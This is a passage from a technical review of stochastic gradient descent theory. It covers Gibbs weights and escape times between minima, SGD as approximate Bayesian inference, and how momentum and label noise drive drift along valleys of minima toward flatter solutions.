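The equations do not cover momentum, which Schmid and Murray leave to future work. An extension would have to follow the joint distribution of parameters and velocities. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, the matrix equation of Liu and colleagues already determines the stationary state this extension must reproduce and the shift of the instability threshold from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η.

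## Choosing between separate minima: Gibbs weights, escape times and the Bayesian reading

The covariance Σ measures how far SGD strays from one minimum, but the loss of a neural network has many. A common argument that SGD prefers flat minima is based on comparing the total probability that the stationary distribution places around each of them. This comparison needs the distribution over the whole parameter space, which has a simple formula only under strong assumptions about the noise.

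### Depth against width

When gradient noise has equal strength in every direction (C = s²I), the stationary density around a quadratic minimum is the Gibbs distribution, proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T), with temperature T = τs². If the noise also has the same strength at every point, the formula holds for any loss that rises fast enough far from the origin.

The weight of a minimum A is the integral of this density over the basin around it. When T is small, nearly all of the integral comes from the bottom of the basin. The Laplace approximation treats the loss there as quadratic and gives

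weight of A ≈ K exp(−L_A/T) / √(det H_A),

where K is the same for every minimum. The determinant is the product of the curvatures, so a wide basin gains weight through the square root and a deep one through the exponential.

For example, a one-parameter loss might have a sharp minimum with loss 0 and curvature 100 and a flat minimum with loss 0.01 and curvature 1. The flat minimum's greater width multiplies its Gibbs weight relative to the sharp one by √100 = 10, and its higher loss divides it by exp(0.01/T). The flat minimum therefore has 3.7 times the weight of the sharp one at T = 0.01, but only about 0.0005 times at T = 0.001. The weights are equal at T ≈ 0.0043.

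Momentum enters τ through the factor 1/(1 − β). With η = 0.1, S = 128 and s = 1, the same two minima compare as follows.

| β | T | Weight of the flat minimum relative to the sharp one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00039 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.0039 | 0.77 |
| 0.95 | 0.0078 | 2.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.039 | 7.7 |

The temperature affects the ratio of the two weights only if the losses differ. If they are equal, the exponentials cancel and the ratio is √(det H_B / det H_A) at any T. Networks that fit all their training data have many minima with nearly the same loss, and the Gibbs formula gives no reason to expect the learning rate, momentum or batch size to change which of these SGD favours.

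The width factor can be enormous when there are many parameters. A minimum with half the curvature of another in 100 directions gets 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times the weight at equal loss. At T = 0.0039, this would offset a loss 0.135 higher. The formula gives infinite weight if any curvature is zero, so it does not apply as it stands to a trained network, whose Hessian usually has many eigenvalues near zero.

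### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

*Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues, 2017) argues that the learning rate, the batch size and the gradient covariance determine the minima that SGD finds, and that the first two matter only through their ratio η/S. Plain SGD runs with the same η/S discretise the same stochastic differential equation, so while the steps are small, their paths should match statistically when compared after the same number of passes through the data. With momentum, the ratio becomes η/((1 − β)S), which is 2τ.

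Their theory has two parts, which rest on different assumptions. One takes a quadratic bowl whose lowest loss is zero and sets C = H. The stationary covariance is then τI, and the average loss for plain SGD is

average loss = η tr(H)/(4S).

If two runs end with the same average loss, the one with the higher η/S must therefore be in a wider bowl, meaning one with a lower tr(H). But this equation holds in every bowl, wide or narrow. It relates a bowl's width to the average loss once SGD is inside, and does not imply that SGD is more likely to enter a wide one.

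The two assumptions also conflict. If the average loss is zero and no example can have a negative loss, every example is at its own lowest loss. Every single-example gradient is then zero, so C = 0, and C = H would require the minimum to have no curvature.

Without the assumption C = H, the average excess loss depends on tr(C) and not on the Hessian. The Hessian still affects how widely the parameters spread, so a full description needs η, S, H and C separately. Numerical experiments have since supported a relation among all four, and suggest that the three-factor version may not hold when C ≠ H.

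The other part of the theory compares minima by deriving the Gibbs weights above, assuming isotropic noise, vanishingly small η/S and exponentially long training. Jastrzębski and colleagues consider these assumptions too restrictive for the result to carry over directly to the practical training of deep networks. Their printed exponent is also a quarter of what their differential equation implies, so it overstates the temperature fourfold. In the two-minimum example at T = 0.001, this would raise the relative weight of the flat minimum from 0.0005 to 0.82. With the exponent corrected, a higher η/S still makes width count for more against depth.

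Their trained networks did have a lower largest Hessian eigenvalue at higher η/S. This fits the Gibbs argument, but other mechanisms could also explain it. SGD becomes unstable at sharp minima when η is large, and it can drift towards flatter parts of a connected valley without crossing any barrier.

### Escape times

A stationary distribution over several minima describes SGD only if SGD moves between them. In 1940, Kramers calculated how long a particle driven by thermal noise takes to escape a potential well. Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) adapted his calculation to SGD in *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*.

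Let ΔL be the height of the barrier, measured from the minimum to the saddle point, the lowest pass out of the basin. Let h_a and h_b be the curvatures at the minimum and at the saddle along the escape direction, with h_b negative. For white noise of temperature T, the mean escape time is

t = (2π/|h_b|) √(|det H_b| / det H_a) exp(ΔL/T).

For two minima A and B on either side of one saddle, the escape time from A divided by the escape time from B is √(det H_B / det H_A) exp((L_B − L_A)/T). This is also the ratio of their Gibbs weights, and SGD spends time in each basin in proportion to the escape time from it.

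Batch noise changes the exponent. Xie and colleagues assume that C equals H near a minimum and equals |H| near a saddle, where |H| has the same eigenvectors but the absolute values of the eigenvalues. The temperature along the escape direction is then ηh_a/(2S) near the minimum and η|h_b|/(2S) near the saddle. The climb happens partly at one temperature and partly at the other, so

t = (2π/|h_b|) exp[(2SΔL/η) (φ/h_a + (1 − φ)/|h_b|)],

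where φ, between 0 and 1, depends on the path. Under white noise, a higher curvature at the minimum shortens the escape only through a square root. Here it also heats the basin, and the escape time falls exponentially. On this basis they conclude that SGD favours flat minima exponentially more than sharp ones.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Inertia*, extended the result to momentum. In the convention used here, and counted in steps, it becomes

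steps = π(1 − β)/(η|h_b|) · [1 + √(1 + 4η|h_b|/(1 − β)²)] · exp[(2(1 − β)SΔL/η) (φ/h_a + (1 − φ)/|h_b|)].

The exponent depends on η and β only through the effective learning rate η/(1 − β). At a fixed effective learning rate, momentum changes only the prefactor, by a ratio that does not depend on h_a. Momentum therefore slows escape from all minima behind the same saddle by the same factor and does not change their relative weights. For η = 0.1, β = 0.9 and |h_b| = 1, escape takes 3.7 times as long as the small-step formula for plain SGD predicts at the same effective learning rate.

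With S = 128, φ = ½ and barriers of height 0.02, SGD leaves a minimum of curvature 2 after about 1,100 steps and one of curvature 1 after about 3,900. With barriers of height 0.1, the times are 5 billion and 3 trillion steps. The flatter minimum then has about 600 times the weight of the sharper one, but no training run lasts long enough for the weights to apply.

This theory also gives a different role to the batch size than the usual summary suggests. For two minima of equal loss, the ratio of the escape times is

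exp[(2(1 − β)SΔLφ/η) (1/h_flat − 1/h_sharp)],

which grows with S. The stationary preference for flat minima is therefore stronger for large batches. When Xie and colleagues explain why large-batch training ends in sharp minima, they do so by time, because the number of steps needed to leave a minimum grows exponentially with S/η. Their explanation is about runs that stop before they become stationary.

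#### What the escape experiments test

They checked the formula on a standard test function in ten dimensions and on fully connected networks, two layers deep and ten units wide, trained on four tabular datasets. They simulated 100 escapes for each setting. The logarithm of the escape rate correlated closely with −S, −1/η and −1/k, where k is a factor multiplying the Hessian. On the test function, the correlations exceeded 0.99.

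The sharpness test replaces L(θ) = f(θ) with f(√k θ), which multiplies the Hessian by k. With ψ = √k θ, the SGD update becomes ψ ← ψ − ηk∇f̂(ψ), which is SGD on the original loss with learning rate ηk, so varying k is equivalent to varying η. Varying k also scales the curvatures at the minimum, h_a, and the saddle, h_b, by the same factor, so the test cannot separate their effects. Isotropic batch noise would give the same exponential dependence on S and η. The experiments support Kramers' exponential law for SGD, but not specifically the claim that the curvature at the minimum sets the rate.

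The assumption about C also has a gap. The curvature along the path from a minimum to a saddle changes sign, so it is zero at some point. If C equalled |H| there too, the noise along the path would vanish while the slope still pushed back towards the minimum, and the diffusion could never cross that point. Escape therefore requires C to differ from |H| on the slope, where the formula has only the undetermined φ.

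### From one basin to many

The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model describes a single basin, and its Gaussian integrates to 1 over that basin. Fitting a Gaussian to each of two minima therefore gives the distribution's local shape around each one but not their relative weights. If the noise is isotropic and constant, the Gibbs formula gives these weights; otherwise, they depend on the loss and noise in the region between the minima.

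One parameter is enough to show this. If the noise strength c varies with θ, the local temperature is T(θ) = τc(θ), and the stationary density of the diffusion model of plain SGD is proportional to

(1/T(θ)) exp(−∫ L′(θ)/T(θ) dθ).

If two minima with the same loss and the same curvature are separated by a barrier of height 0.1, a constant temperature T gives them equal weights. If T is instead 0.01 everywhere to the left of the barrier and 0.02 everywhere to the right, the quieter left basin has √2 · e⁵, or about 210, times the weight of the right one. This ratio depends on the height of the barrier, which never appears in a ratio of Gibbs weights, and any change of noise on the slopes would also affect it. Measurements at the two minima alone therefore cannot determine the ratio.

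The time SGD spends in a basin is the average length of a visit multiplied by the number of visits. Xie and colleagues set a basin's weight proportional to its escape time alone. That holds for the two connected basins in their proposition, but with more than two, some may be easier to enter than others and so be visited more often.

Crossing between basins may also be impossible, not just slow, because batch noise is bounded, as in the two-function example of Li and colleagues. The starting point and early training then determine which basin SGD ends up in, and the stationary distribution over all minima does not describe its behaviour.

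#### Flatness measured by the Fisher matrix

The flatness of a minimum depends on how the model is parametrised. In a network with rectified linear units, which pass positive inputs as they are and set negative ones to zero, multiplying the weights of one layer by 10 and dividing those of the next by 10 leaves the network's predictions unchanged but changes the Hessian. Dinh and co-workers raised this in 2017 as an objection to explaining generalisation by flatness.

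Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, respond by measuring curvature relative to the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how much the model's predicted probabilities change with each change of the parameters. Their Riemannian sharpness, tr(G⁻¹H), does not change when the model is reparametrised. They assume the gradient noise is proportional to G and conclude that the stationary probability of a basin is proportional to √(det G / det H), and that SGD therefore concentrates exponentially on minima of low Riemannian sharpness.

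The proof does not establish this. It starts from a density proportional to exp(−SL/η), but that density balances drift and noise only where G∇L = 2∇L. Integrating it over a basin gives a factor of 1/√(det H), which does not depend on G. G enters when Ahmed and colleagues multiply and divide by √(det G) and then drop the factor in the denominator, although it differs between minima. They acknowledge in the proof that the basin's mass depends only on H in this approximation, and that the density holds only locally.

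√(det G / det H) is proportional to the volume of the correct local Gaussian, whose covariance is ηGH⁻¹/(2S) if G and H commute. The weight of a basin is this volume multiplied by the density at its centre, which a local calculation cannot give. If G = H, as people often argue for a well-fitted model, the Riemannian sharpness is just the number of parameters, so it is the same at every minimum. The generalisation bound in the same work also falls, as printed, when the Riemannian sharpness rises, which is the opposite of what the text concludes.

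#### Exact distributions that are not Gibbs

A few models can be solved exactly with their real batch noise. Ziyin, Li and Ueda (2025), in *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, solve the continuous-time equation for plain SGD on products of parameters. The simplest case has two parameters, u and w, and the loss (uwx − y)² for an example with input x and label y, so only the product v = uw affects the predictions.

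The noise here depends on position. At u = w = 0 every example's gradient vanishes, so SGD that starts there stays there, even though the point is a saddle of the average loss. The stationary distribution is therefore not unique. Any mixture of a point mass at zero and a spread-out solution is stationary, and the starting point determines which one a run reaches. For positively correlated x and y, the spread-out part covers only positive v and near zero behaves like

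v^(a/2 − 3/2), with a = S·E[xy]/(η·Var[xy]).

This density can be normalised only if a > 1. When η/S exceeds the threshold E[xy]/Var[xy], only the point mass at zero remains, so SGD ends at the saddle and learns nothing. When η/S is between a third of the threshold and the threshold itself, the density is infinite at zero but still spreads over other values of v. As η/S approaches the threshold, more gradient noise makes the parameters fluctuate less, until the fluctuation disappears. A Gibbs distribution, by contrast, always has its highest density at the lowest loss and widens as the temperature rises.

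The threshold's relevance depends on the data. Suppose x is standard Gaussian and y = x plus noise of variance σ². The threshold is then η/S = 1/(2 + σ²). With σ² = 1 and S = 32, reaching it would take a learning rate of about 10.7, but gradient descent is already unstable above 0.5 at the minimum u = w = 1, where the largest curvature is 4. With σ² = 100 and the same S, the threshold falls to η = 0.31, which is inside the stable range. So the collapse to zero requires very small batches or very noisy labels, but the Gibbs form breaks down at any noise level.

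### SGD as approximate Bayesian inference

If the loss L(θ) is the average negative log-likelihood over N examples plus the negative log-prior divided by N, the Bayesian posterior is proportional to exp(−N L(θ)), which is a Gibbs distribution at temperature 1/N. If SGD with isotropic noise and T = 1/N ran long enough, the fraction of time it spent near each minimum would match that minimum's posterior probability. The two-minimum example at T = 0.001 then corresponds to a posterior from 1,000 examples.

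Mandt and colleagues ask for less. They stay in one basin, where the posterior is approximately a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/N, and choose the settings of SGD that bring its stationary distribution closest. Their measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions coincide. For two Gaussians with the same centre and D parameters it is

KL = ½ [N tr(HΣ) − log det(NH) − log det Σ − D].

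Write ρ for the ratio η/((1 − β)S). The Lyapunov equation gives tr(HΣ) = ½ρ tr(C). If Σ equals ρ times a matrix that does not depend on the settings, then log det Σ = D log ρ + constant. What remains to minimise is ½[½Nρ tr(C) − D log ρ], and the best value is

η/((1 − β)S) = 2D/(N tr C).

In effect, the rule chooses the learning rate at which SGD's average loss exceeds the minimum by D/(2N), the same as the average excess under the posterior. For a dataset of 4,898 examples, 11 parameters and batches of 100, it gives η = 0.45/tr(C) without momentum and 0.045/tr(C) at β = 0.9.

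#### When the ratio is enough

The derivation pulls ρ out of log det Σ, which works only if Σ depends on η, β and S through ρ alone. This is true in the continuous model if H and C commute, or if friction is strong. In the general solution for momentum, the correlations between directions of different curvature also depend on η/(1 − β)². These correlations change det Σ but not tr(HΣ), so two settings with the same ρ can have stationary distributions at different distances from the posterior.

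Momentum then helps, because the posterior has no correlations between the Hessian's eigenvectors and raising β at fixed ρ shrinks those of SGD. In the earlier example with curvatures 1 and 2, where η = 0.1 and β = 0.9, the KL divergence is 0.38 lower than the simple formula implies. The best η at a given β also moves away from 2D(1 − β)S/(N tr C), because changing η now alters the shape of Σ as well as its size. The rule still holds for the batch size, because Σ at fixed η and β is proportional to 1/S if C is constant. The best S therefore makes ρ equal to 2D/(N tr C), up to finite-step corrections.

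#### Regression experiments

Tuning the ratio scales the covariance but cannot change its shape, which comes from the noise. If C = σ²H, SGD spreads equally in all directions, whereas the posterior is narrower in directions of higher curvature. At the best ratio, the KL divergence is (D/2) log(M/G), where M and G are the arithmetic and geometric means of the curvatures, so it is zero only if all curvatures are equal.

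Mandt and colleagues measured the mismatch for SGD without momentum, using linear regression on wine-quality and protein-structure data and logistic regression on skin-pixel data. They compared SGD at the best learning rate with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds white noise to SGD, and black-box variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior. They also replaced the learning rate with the matrix (2S/N)C⁻¹, which in theory makes the match exact. The table gives the KL divergences.

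| Method | Wine | Skin | Protein |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, best single learning rate | 18.7 | 0.471 | 1000.9 |
| SGD, full matrix | 0.7 | 0.005 | 1.8 |
| Langevin dynamics | 2.9 | 0.905 | 4.5 |
| Black-box variational inference | 44.7 | 5.74 | 478.1 |

The large divergences come from the shape of SGD's stationary distribution, which a single learning rate cannot correct. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model itself held up, since its predictions closely matched the measured spread of SGD in two-dimensional projections. For the protein data, which has 8 features, a divergence of 1,000 means the approximation is very far from the posterior. SGD came closer to the posterior than variational inference only on the other two datasets.

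Averaging can also correct the shape. If C = H, the parameters at individual steps spread equally in all directions, but Mandt and colleagues show that their mean over one pass through the data has approximately the posterior covariance H⁻¹/N, provided η/S is large enough for the parameters to lose correlation with their starting values within that pass.

The local distribution has uses beyond posterior sampling. Wang and Mao (2022), in *Two Facets of SDE Under an Information-Theoretic Lens*, bound the expected gap between test and training loss by the KL divergence between SGD's steady state and a reference distribution. This kind of bound depends on how much the training sample influences the final parameters, so it does not require SGD to sample the posterior.

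For models with rescaling symmetries, such as the product uw, Ziyin and colleagues find that the divergence between SGD's stationary distribution and the posterior is infinite. Batch noise drives u² and w² together, and in the stationary state SGD stays on the set where they are equal, which has zero volume, whereas the posterior spreads over all combinations of u and w. Discrete steps do not remove the effect here, because each plain SGD update multiplies u² − w² by 1 − η²g², where g is the derivative of the batch loss with respect to uw. No choice of η and S removes the mismatch, and Ziyin and colleagues suggest eliminating such symmetries from the loss before using SGD for variational inference.

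## Slow drift along valleys of minima

Crossing a barrier between two minima can take longer than any training run. In models with more parameters than data, the minima typically form connected valleys, so SGD can reach a different solution by moving along the valley floor, without crossing a barrier. The Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model has no force along the floor, but the third-order term of the loss provides one by coupling fluctuations across the valley to the position along it.

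### How fluctuations across a valley push along it

The smallest example has one parameter x across the valley and one parameter y along it, with loss

L(x, y) = ½h(y)x².

Every point with x = 0 is a minimum. The curvature across the valley is h(y), so the valley is wider where h is smaller. The gradient in the y direction is ½h′(y)x², which is zero at x = 0 and has the sign of h′(y) on both sides of the valley. A gradient step from either side therefore also moves y slightly towards the wider part of the valley.

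Batch noise keeps x away from zero. If x fluctuates with variance Σ, the average gradient along the valley is ½h′(y)Σ. Averaging the velocity update over many steps turns this into a speed. As long as SGD draws its batches independently and the average velocity hardly changes,

⟨v⟩ = −⟨∇L⟩/(1 − β),

so y moves by −(η/(1 − β)) · ½h′(y)Σ per step on average.

The general case works the same way. Write the parameters as a point on the floor plus a fluctuation ξ with mean zero and covariance Σ. To second order in ξ, component i of the gradient is

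(Hξ)ᵢ + ½ξᵀ(∂ᵢH)ξ.

The first term averages to zero and the second to ½ tr(Σ ∂ᵢH), which is the derivative of ½ tr(ΣH) with Σ held fixed. Across the valley, the restoring force balances this push, so the mean only shifts slightly towards lower curvature, as found earlier for a single minimum. Along the floor there is no restoring force, so the push has a cumulative effect.

On average, then, the parameters descend the effective loss L + ½ tr(ΣH), which Schmid and Murray derive for plain SGD without assuming a stationary Σ or a valley.

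Holding Σ fixed when taking the derivative changes the result. Suppose the noise has equal strength in every direction, so that Σ = τs²H⁻¹ across the valley. Then ½ tr(ΣH), and therefore the average loss, is the same everywhere on the valley floor. But tr(H⁻¹∂ᵢH) is the derivative of log det H, so the parameters still drift down the slope of ½τs² log det H, where the determinant covers only the curved directions. This is the effect of the width factor 1/√(det H) in the Gibbs weights, acting here as a force that needs no barrier crossings and so can act within an ordinary run.

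For general noise, the drift may not descend any function. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, derive the drift for any noise covariance. The drift's weight on each curvature depends on H and C at the current point, so the penalty changes as the parameters move. They construct an example in which mini-batch SGD circulates forever.

### Noise proportional to the Hessian

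The drift takes its simplest form when C = σ²H. The continuous-time covariance is then Σ = τσ²I in the curved directions, the same at every point of the floor, and the effective loss becomes

L + ½τσ² tr H = L + (ησ²/(4(1 − β)S)) tr H.

SGD with momentum then behaves as if the loss contained a penalty on tr H, the sum of the curvatures. Each step moves the parameters along the floor by −η²σ²/(4(1 − β)²S) times the gradient of tr H. In the example, with η = 0.1, β = 0.9, S = 128, σ = 1 and h′ = 1, y moves 0.002 per step and takes about 500 steps to move a distance of 1. Plain SGD with the same η takes about 51,000 steps.

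Label noise produces this covariance. In regression with squared loss, suppose that every step adds fresh random noise of variance σ² to each label in the batch. At a point where the model's prediction f fits the original labels exactly, each example's gradient is its label noise times −∇f. The covariance of these gradients is σ² times the average of ∇f∇fᵀ. This average equals the Hessian, because the Hessian's other term is proportional to the errors, which are zero here. Without label noise, every example's gradient is zero at such a point and SGD stops.

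Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) identified this drift in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They expanded the SGD update to third order around a point with zero training error and found that its leading part is an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process with equal spread in every curved direction. The drift lowers a penalty equal to the average of |∇f|² over the training examples, which at zero error is proportional to tr H. Their theorem concerns small movements. If SGD starts within about √η of a zero-error point where the penalty still slopes along the valley, then after η^(−1.6) steps it has almost certainly moved a distance of order η^0.4 and lowered the penalty. If the penalty has no slope there, SGD stays close.

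In a model that is linear in its parameters, ∇f is constant, so tr H is the same everywhere and the drift vanishes. Where the model is a product of parameters, the penalty can select simple solutions. Blanc and colleagues trained a factorised model to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The training error soon reached zero with and without label noise. The test error stayed high without label noise, but with it fell to zero over a time proportional to 1/η². For this model the penalty amounts to the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values), which favours low rank. *The Inductive Bias of Flatness Regularization for Deep Matrix Factorization* (2023) likewise found that SGD with label noise reached solutions of minimal nuclear norm, and that SGD without it had a much larger final test loss.

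The two-parameter product model, with prediction uwx and loss ½(uwx − y)², allows an exact check. Its minima lie on a hyperbola where uw is constant, and tr H there is u² + w² times the average ⟨x²⟩, so the penalty is lowest where |u| = |w|. For plain SGD, the predicted drift along the hyperbola shrinks u² − w² by a fraction η²σ²⟨x²⟩/S per step. The exact factor 1 − η²g² found earlier gives the same rate, because with label noise the squared derivative g² of the batch loss averages σ²⟨x²⟩/S on the hyperbola.

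#### Larger steps and longer runs

Damian and colleagues extended the result to large learning rates and large distances. For plain SGD with label noise, they replace tr H by

R = −(1/(2η)) tr log(I − ηH/2),

with the coefficient λ = ησ²/S in front. For small η, R tends to ¼ tr H. As the largest curvature approaches the stability limit 2/η, that curvature dominates R, so large steps penalise steep directions more than proportionally.

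Their main theorem assumes that the predictions and their first two derivatives vary smoothly, that ηh stays a fixed distance below 2, and that the loss is not too flat near its minima. SGD must also start close to a point with almost zero loss. Within a number of steps that grows polynomially in the required accuracy, it passes near a point where the gradient of L/λ + R is almost zero. The theorem does not show that SGD stays there or that the point has the lowest R in the valley.

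With momentum the penalty becomes

R = −((1 + β)/(2η)) tr log(I − ηH/(2(1 + β))),  λ = ησ²/((1 − β)S).

The formula Damian and colleagues print for momentum lacks the leading minus sign that their version without momentum has. For C = σ²H, the exact discrete covariance is Σ = τσ²(I − ηH/(2(1 + β)))⁻¹, and integrating ½ tr(Σ ∂ᵢH) again gives λR. At equal effective learning rate, plain SGD and SGD with momentum therefore have the same penalty at leading order, and momentum reduces the extra penalty on steep directions. For SGD with momentum, Damian and colleagues prove only a local result, which follows the run for a limited time around one reference point.

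Damian and colleagues tested the theory on a ResNet-18 image-recognition network trained on CIFAR-10, starting from two zero-loss points that generalise badly. The first came from full-batch gradient descent and had 76% test accuracy. The second came from training the network to memorise random labels and then training it on the true ones, and had 48%. SGD with randomly flipped labels matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD from random initialisation when started from the first point, and came within 1% of it when started from the second. Test accuracy correlated strongly with tr H. It improved further in runs with β = 0.9, which they attribute to the tenfold larger λ, though the effective learning rate also rose tenfold.

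The drift formula assumes that the fluctuations across the valley settle before the parameters have moved far along it. Fluctuations in directions with very small h settle too slowly for this. Blanc and colleagues explain the effect for learning rates well below the smallest non-zero curvature, which may be close to zero in a large network. Damian and colleagues avoid this condition by bounding the error from directions with very small h.

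### Momentum at equal effective learning rate

Li, Wang and Arora (2022) proved a limit theorem for the drift of plain SGD along a valley. Wang and colleagues restate the theorem and extend it to momentum. It uses a map Φ that sends each point near the valley to the point on the valley floor where gradient flow from it ends. A batch gradient pushes the parameters off the floor, and the flow brings them back, usually to a slightly different point.

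In the example, a kick of size δ across the valley decays as δe^(−ht). Meanwhile y moves with velocity −½h′δ²e^(−2ht), for a total displacement of −h′δ²/(4h). Under plain SGD the average of δ² is η²c/S, so with c = σ²h each kick moves y by −η²σ²h′/(4S) on average, which agrees with the covariance calculation. With momentum, a single gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − β) times itself, so the displacement grows by a factor of 1/(1 − β)².

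The total drift per step is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so the number of steps needed to drift a fixed distance is proportional to the inverse square of the learning rate. On that time scale, as the learning rate goes to zero, SGD follows a stochastic differential equation on the valley floor. Its drift is the average displacement under Φ, and its diffusion comes from noise along the floor. With label noise there is no diffusion, and the equation reduces to gradient flow on tr H.

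Wang and colleagues compare SGD with and without momentum at the same effective learning rate α = η/(1 − β). They let β approach 1 as α falls, with 1 − β proportional to α^p.

**Runs of order 1/α steps.** For p between 0 and 1, excluding 1, SGD with momentum and plain SGD at learning rate α are weak approximations of each other, with an error of at most a constant times

√(α/(1 − β)) = √η/(1 − β).

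The theorem assumes a smooth loss with a Lipschitz gradient (one that changes at a bounded rate), a smooth and bounded noise covariance, and bounded moments of the noise. The standard deviation of the gradient noise may grow as fast as 1/√α, the rate at which noise still affects the limit. The constant in the bound depends on the length of the run and on the function being averaged. The expression is 0.32 at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9, and 3.2 at η = 0.1 with the same β, so the bound may be uninformative at common learning rates.

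**Runs of order 1/α² steps.** The theorem for this regime assumes that the noise has fixed strength and the minima form a smooth valley. It also assumes that the Hessian's rank equals the number of directions across the valley, and that gradient flow from nearby points ends on the valley floor. For p strictly between 0 and 1, both algorithms then converge in distribution to the same motion along the floor, provided that motion does not break down in finite time. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and it does not formally cover a fixed β because it requires β to approach 1, however slowly.

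Under these conditions momentum leaves the implicit regularisation unchanged for any noise covariance the theorem allows. Momentum can change the shape of Σ, but that change depends on η/(1 − β)² = α/(1 − β), which goes to zero when p < 1. Wang and colleagues note that the two algorithms no longer have the same limit at p = 1. There 1 − β is proportional to √η, the scaling under which inertia remained in the limit in the earlier theorem for momentum.

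Algorithms with the same final distribution can follow different-looking paths. Wang and colleagues show this by measuring path length in the example with no minimum, where momentum smooths the steps but hardly changes the final spread. With noise of standard deviation α^(−1/3) and 1 − β = α^(3/4), both algorithms' paths converge to the same straight line as α falls. The length of the plain SGD path grows without limit, while the length of the momentum path converges to that of the line. So the jaggedness of a training curve is a poor guide to how random the final parameters are.

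### Raising momentum at a fixed learning rate

Cowsik, Can and Glorioso (2022), in *Flatter, Faster*, look for the β that moves the parameters along the valley fastest at a given η. With label noise, they derive the same drift as above, proportional to η²/(1 − β)². Raising β speeds up this drift but eventually slows the return to the valley floor, because underdamped oscillations take about 2/(1 − β) steps to die out. The slower of the two processes sets the training time.

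The analysis takes 1 − β proportional to η^γ and compares how the two times grow as η falls. The table omits constants and the noise strength, which is the same throughout.

| γ | Steps to return to the floor | Steps to drift along it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed β) | η^(−1) | η^(−2) |
| 1/2 | η^(−1/2) | η^(−1) |
| 2/3 | η^(−2/3) | η^(−2/3) |
| 0.8 | η^(−0.8) | η^(−0.4) |

The longer of the two times is shortest at γ = 2/3, where they are equal. With this γ, halving η means dividing 1 − β by about 1.6. In a two-layer linear network, the best 1 − β also grows with the cube root of the noise variance.

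This is consistent with the equivalence theorems. The drift formula depends on η and β only through α, so plain SGD at learning rate α would drift just as fast. If it remained stable, it would also return to the valley floor sooner, after about 1/(αh) steps. Cowsik and colleagues find an acceleration because they hold η fixed as β rises, which increases α.

The best scaling also lies outside the range of the theorems. If 1 − β is proportional to η^(2/3), then α is proportional to η^(1/3) and 1 − β to α², so p = 2. Wang and colleagues regard p > 1 as excessively heavy momentum that usually slows training. Cowsik and colleagues derive the drift formula in this regime by taking the noise to zero before η, so that the return to the valley floor is always faster than the drift along it. This separation of timescales ends at the optimum, so the optimal scaling is supported by a scaling argument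 and experiments, but not by the limit theorem.

For noise other than label noise, momentum this heavy can also change the direction of the drift. The equation of Cowsik and colleagues contains the covariance across the valley, including the term in (hᵢ − hⱼ)² that the formula of Mandt and colleagues omits. Cowsik and colleagues find that this term becomes negligible for small η only if γ < 1/2, the same condition as p < 1.

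Their measurements support the exponent. On the two-layer linear network, with five data points and learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, the convergence time followed the predicted powers of η, and the fitted constant in 1 − β = Kη^γ was about 0.2, against a predicted 0.17. The optimum stayed at γ = 2/3 with tanh and rectified linear units. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they first trained without noise to perfect training accuracy and then ran SGD with label noise for a fixed number of epochs at many values of β. The β with the best test accuracy followed

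1 − β = 0.11 η^0.66.

At η = 1 this gives β = 0.89, close to the usual 0.9. At η = 0.1 it gives β = 0.976 and an effective learning rate of about 4. Plain SGD at that rate would diverge in any direction with curvature above about 0.5, while SGD with momentum is stable up to a curvature of about 40. So in a network with some steep directions, plain SGD may be unable to match the drift that momentum allows.

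### Penalties from finite steps

Finite steps also regularise without any noise or stationary distribution. Plain gradient descent with learning rate η follows gradient flow on L + (η/4)|∇L|² more closely than gradient flow on L. Ghosh, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit regularization in Heavy-ball momentum accelerated stochastic gradient descent*, derive the counterpart for momentum. After the first few steps, the parameters follow a flow at speed 1/(1 − β) on the modified loss

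L + ((1 + β)η/(4(1 − β)²)) |∇L|²,

with an error of order η² over runs of order 1/η steps. The extra force is the inertial correction that distinguished the two candidate masses in the derivation of the Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model. At equal effective learning rate, its coefficient is (1 + β)/(1 − β) times that of plain gradient descent, or 19 times at β = 0.9.

One experiment compared momentum coefficients β = 0, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 on the loss ½(y − w₁w₂x)², whose minima form a hyperbola. All runs had the same starting point and an effective learning rate of 0.01. Every run ended on the hyperbola, and the runs with higher β ended at points with smaller w₁² + w₂².

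This penalty vanishes on the valley floor, because ∇L is zero there. It can affect where the parameters reach the floor but cannot move them along it afterwards. With label noise, by contrast, the fluctuation penalty keeps acting after the loss has stopped falling.

Cattaneo and Shigida (2025), in *Modified Loss of Momentum Gradient Descent*, isolate the effect of memory by comparing momentum with plain gradient descent, which also takes discrete steps. They prove that, for a small enough η and a fixed loss, all runs quickly approach a set of positions and velocities on which momentum is exactly plain gradient descent on a modified loss. For least squares, the modified loss has an explicit form as long as ηh < (1 − √β)² in every direction. Above this limit, the heavy-ball update oscillates and the position alone no longer determines the next step. Just below it, the effective learning rate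 in the steepest direction is close to η/(1 − √β), which is about 19.5η at β = 0.9, compared with 10η in flat directions.

Training on batches also adds a penalty on the variance of the gradient. Ghosh and colleagues obtain it by averaging their modified loss over the choice of batches. Cattaneo and Shigida average over random orders of one pass through the data, and use the same calculation as a warm-up in *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (Cattaneo and Shigida, 2026), which is mainly about Adam. The table gives each coefficient relative to the loss, with the common speed-up 1/(1 − β) divided out, and its value at β = 0.9.

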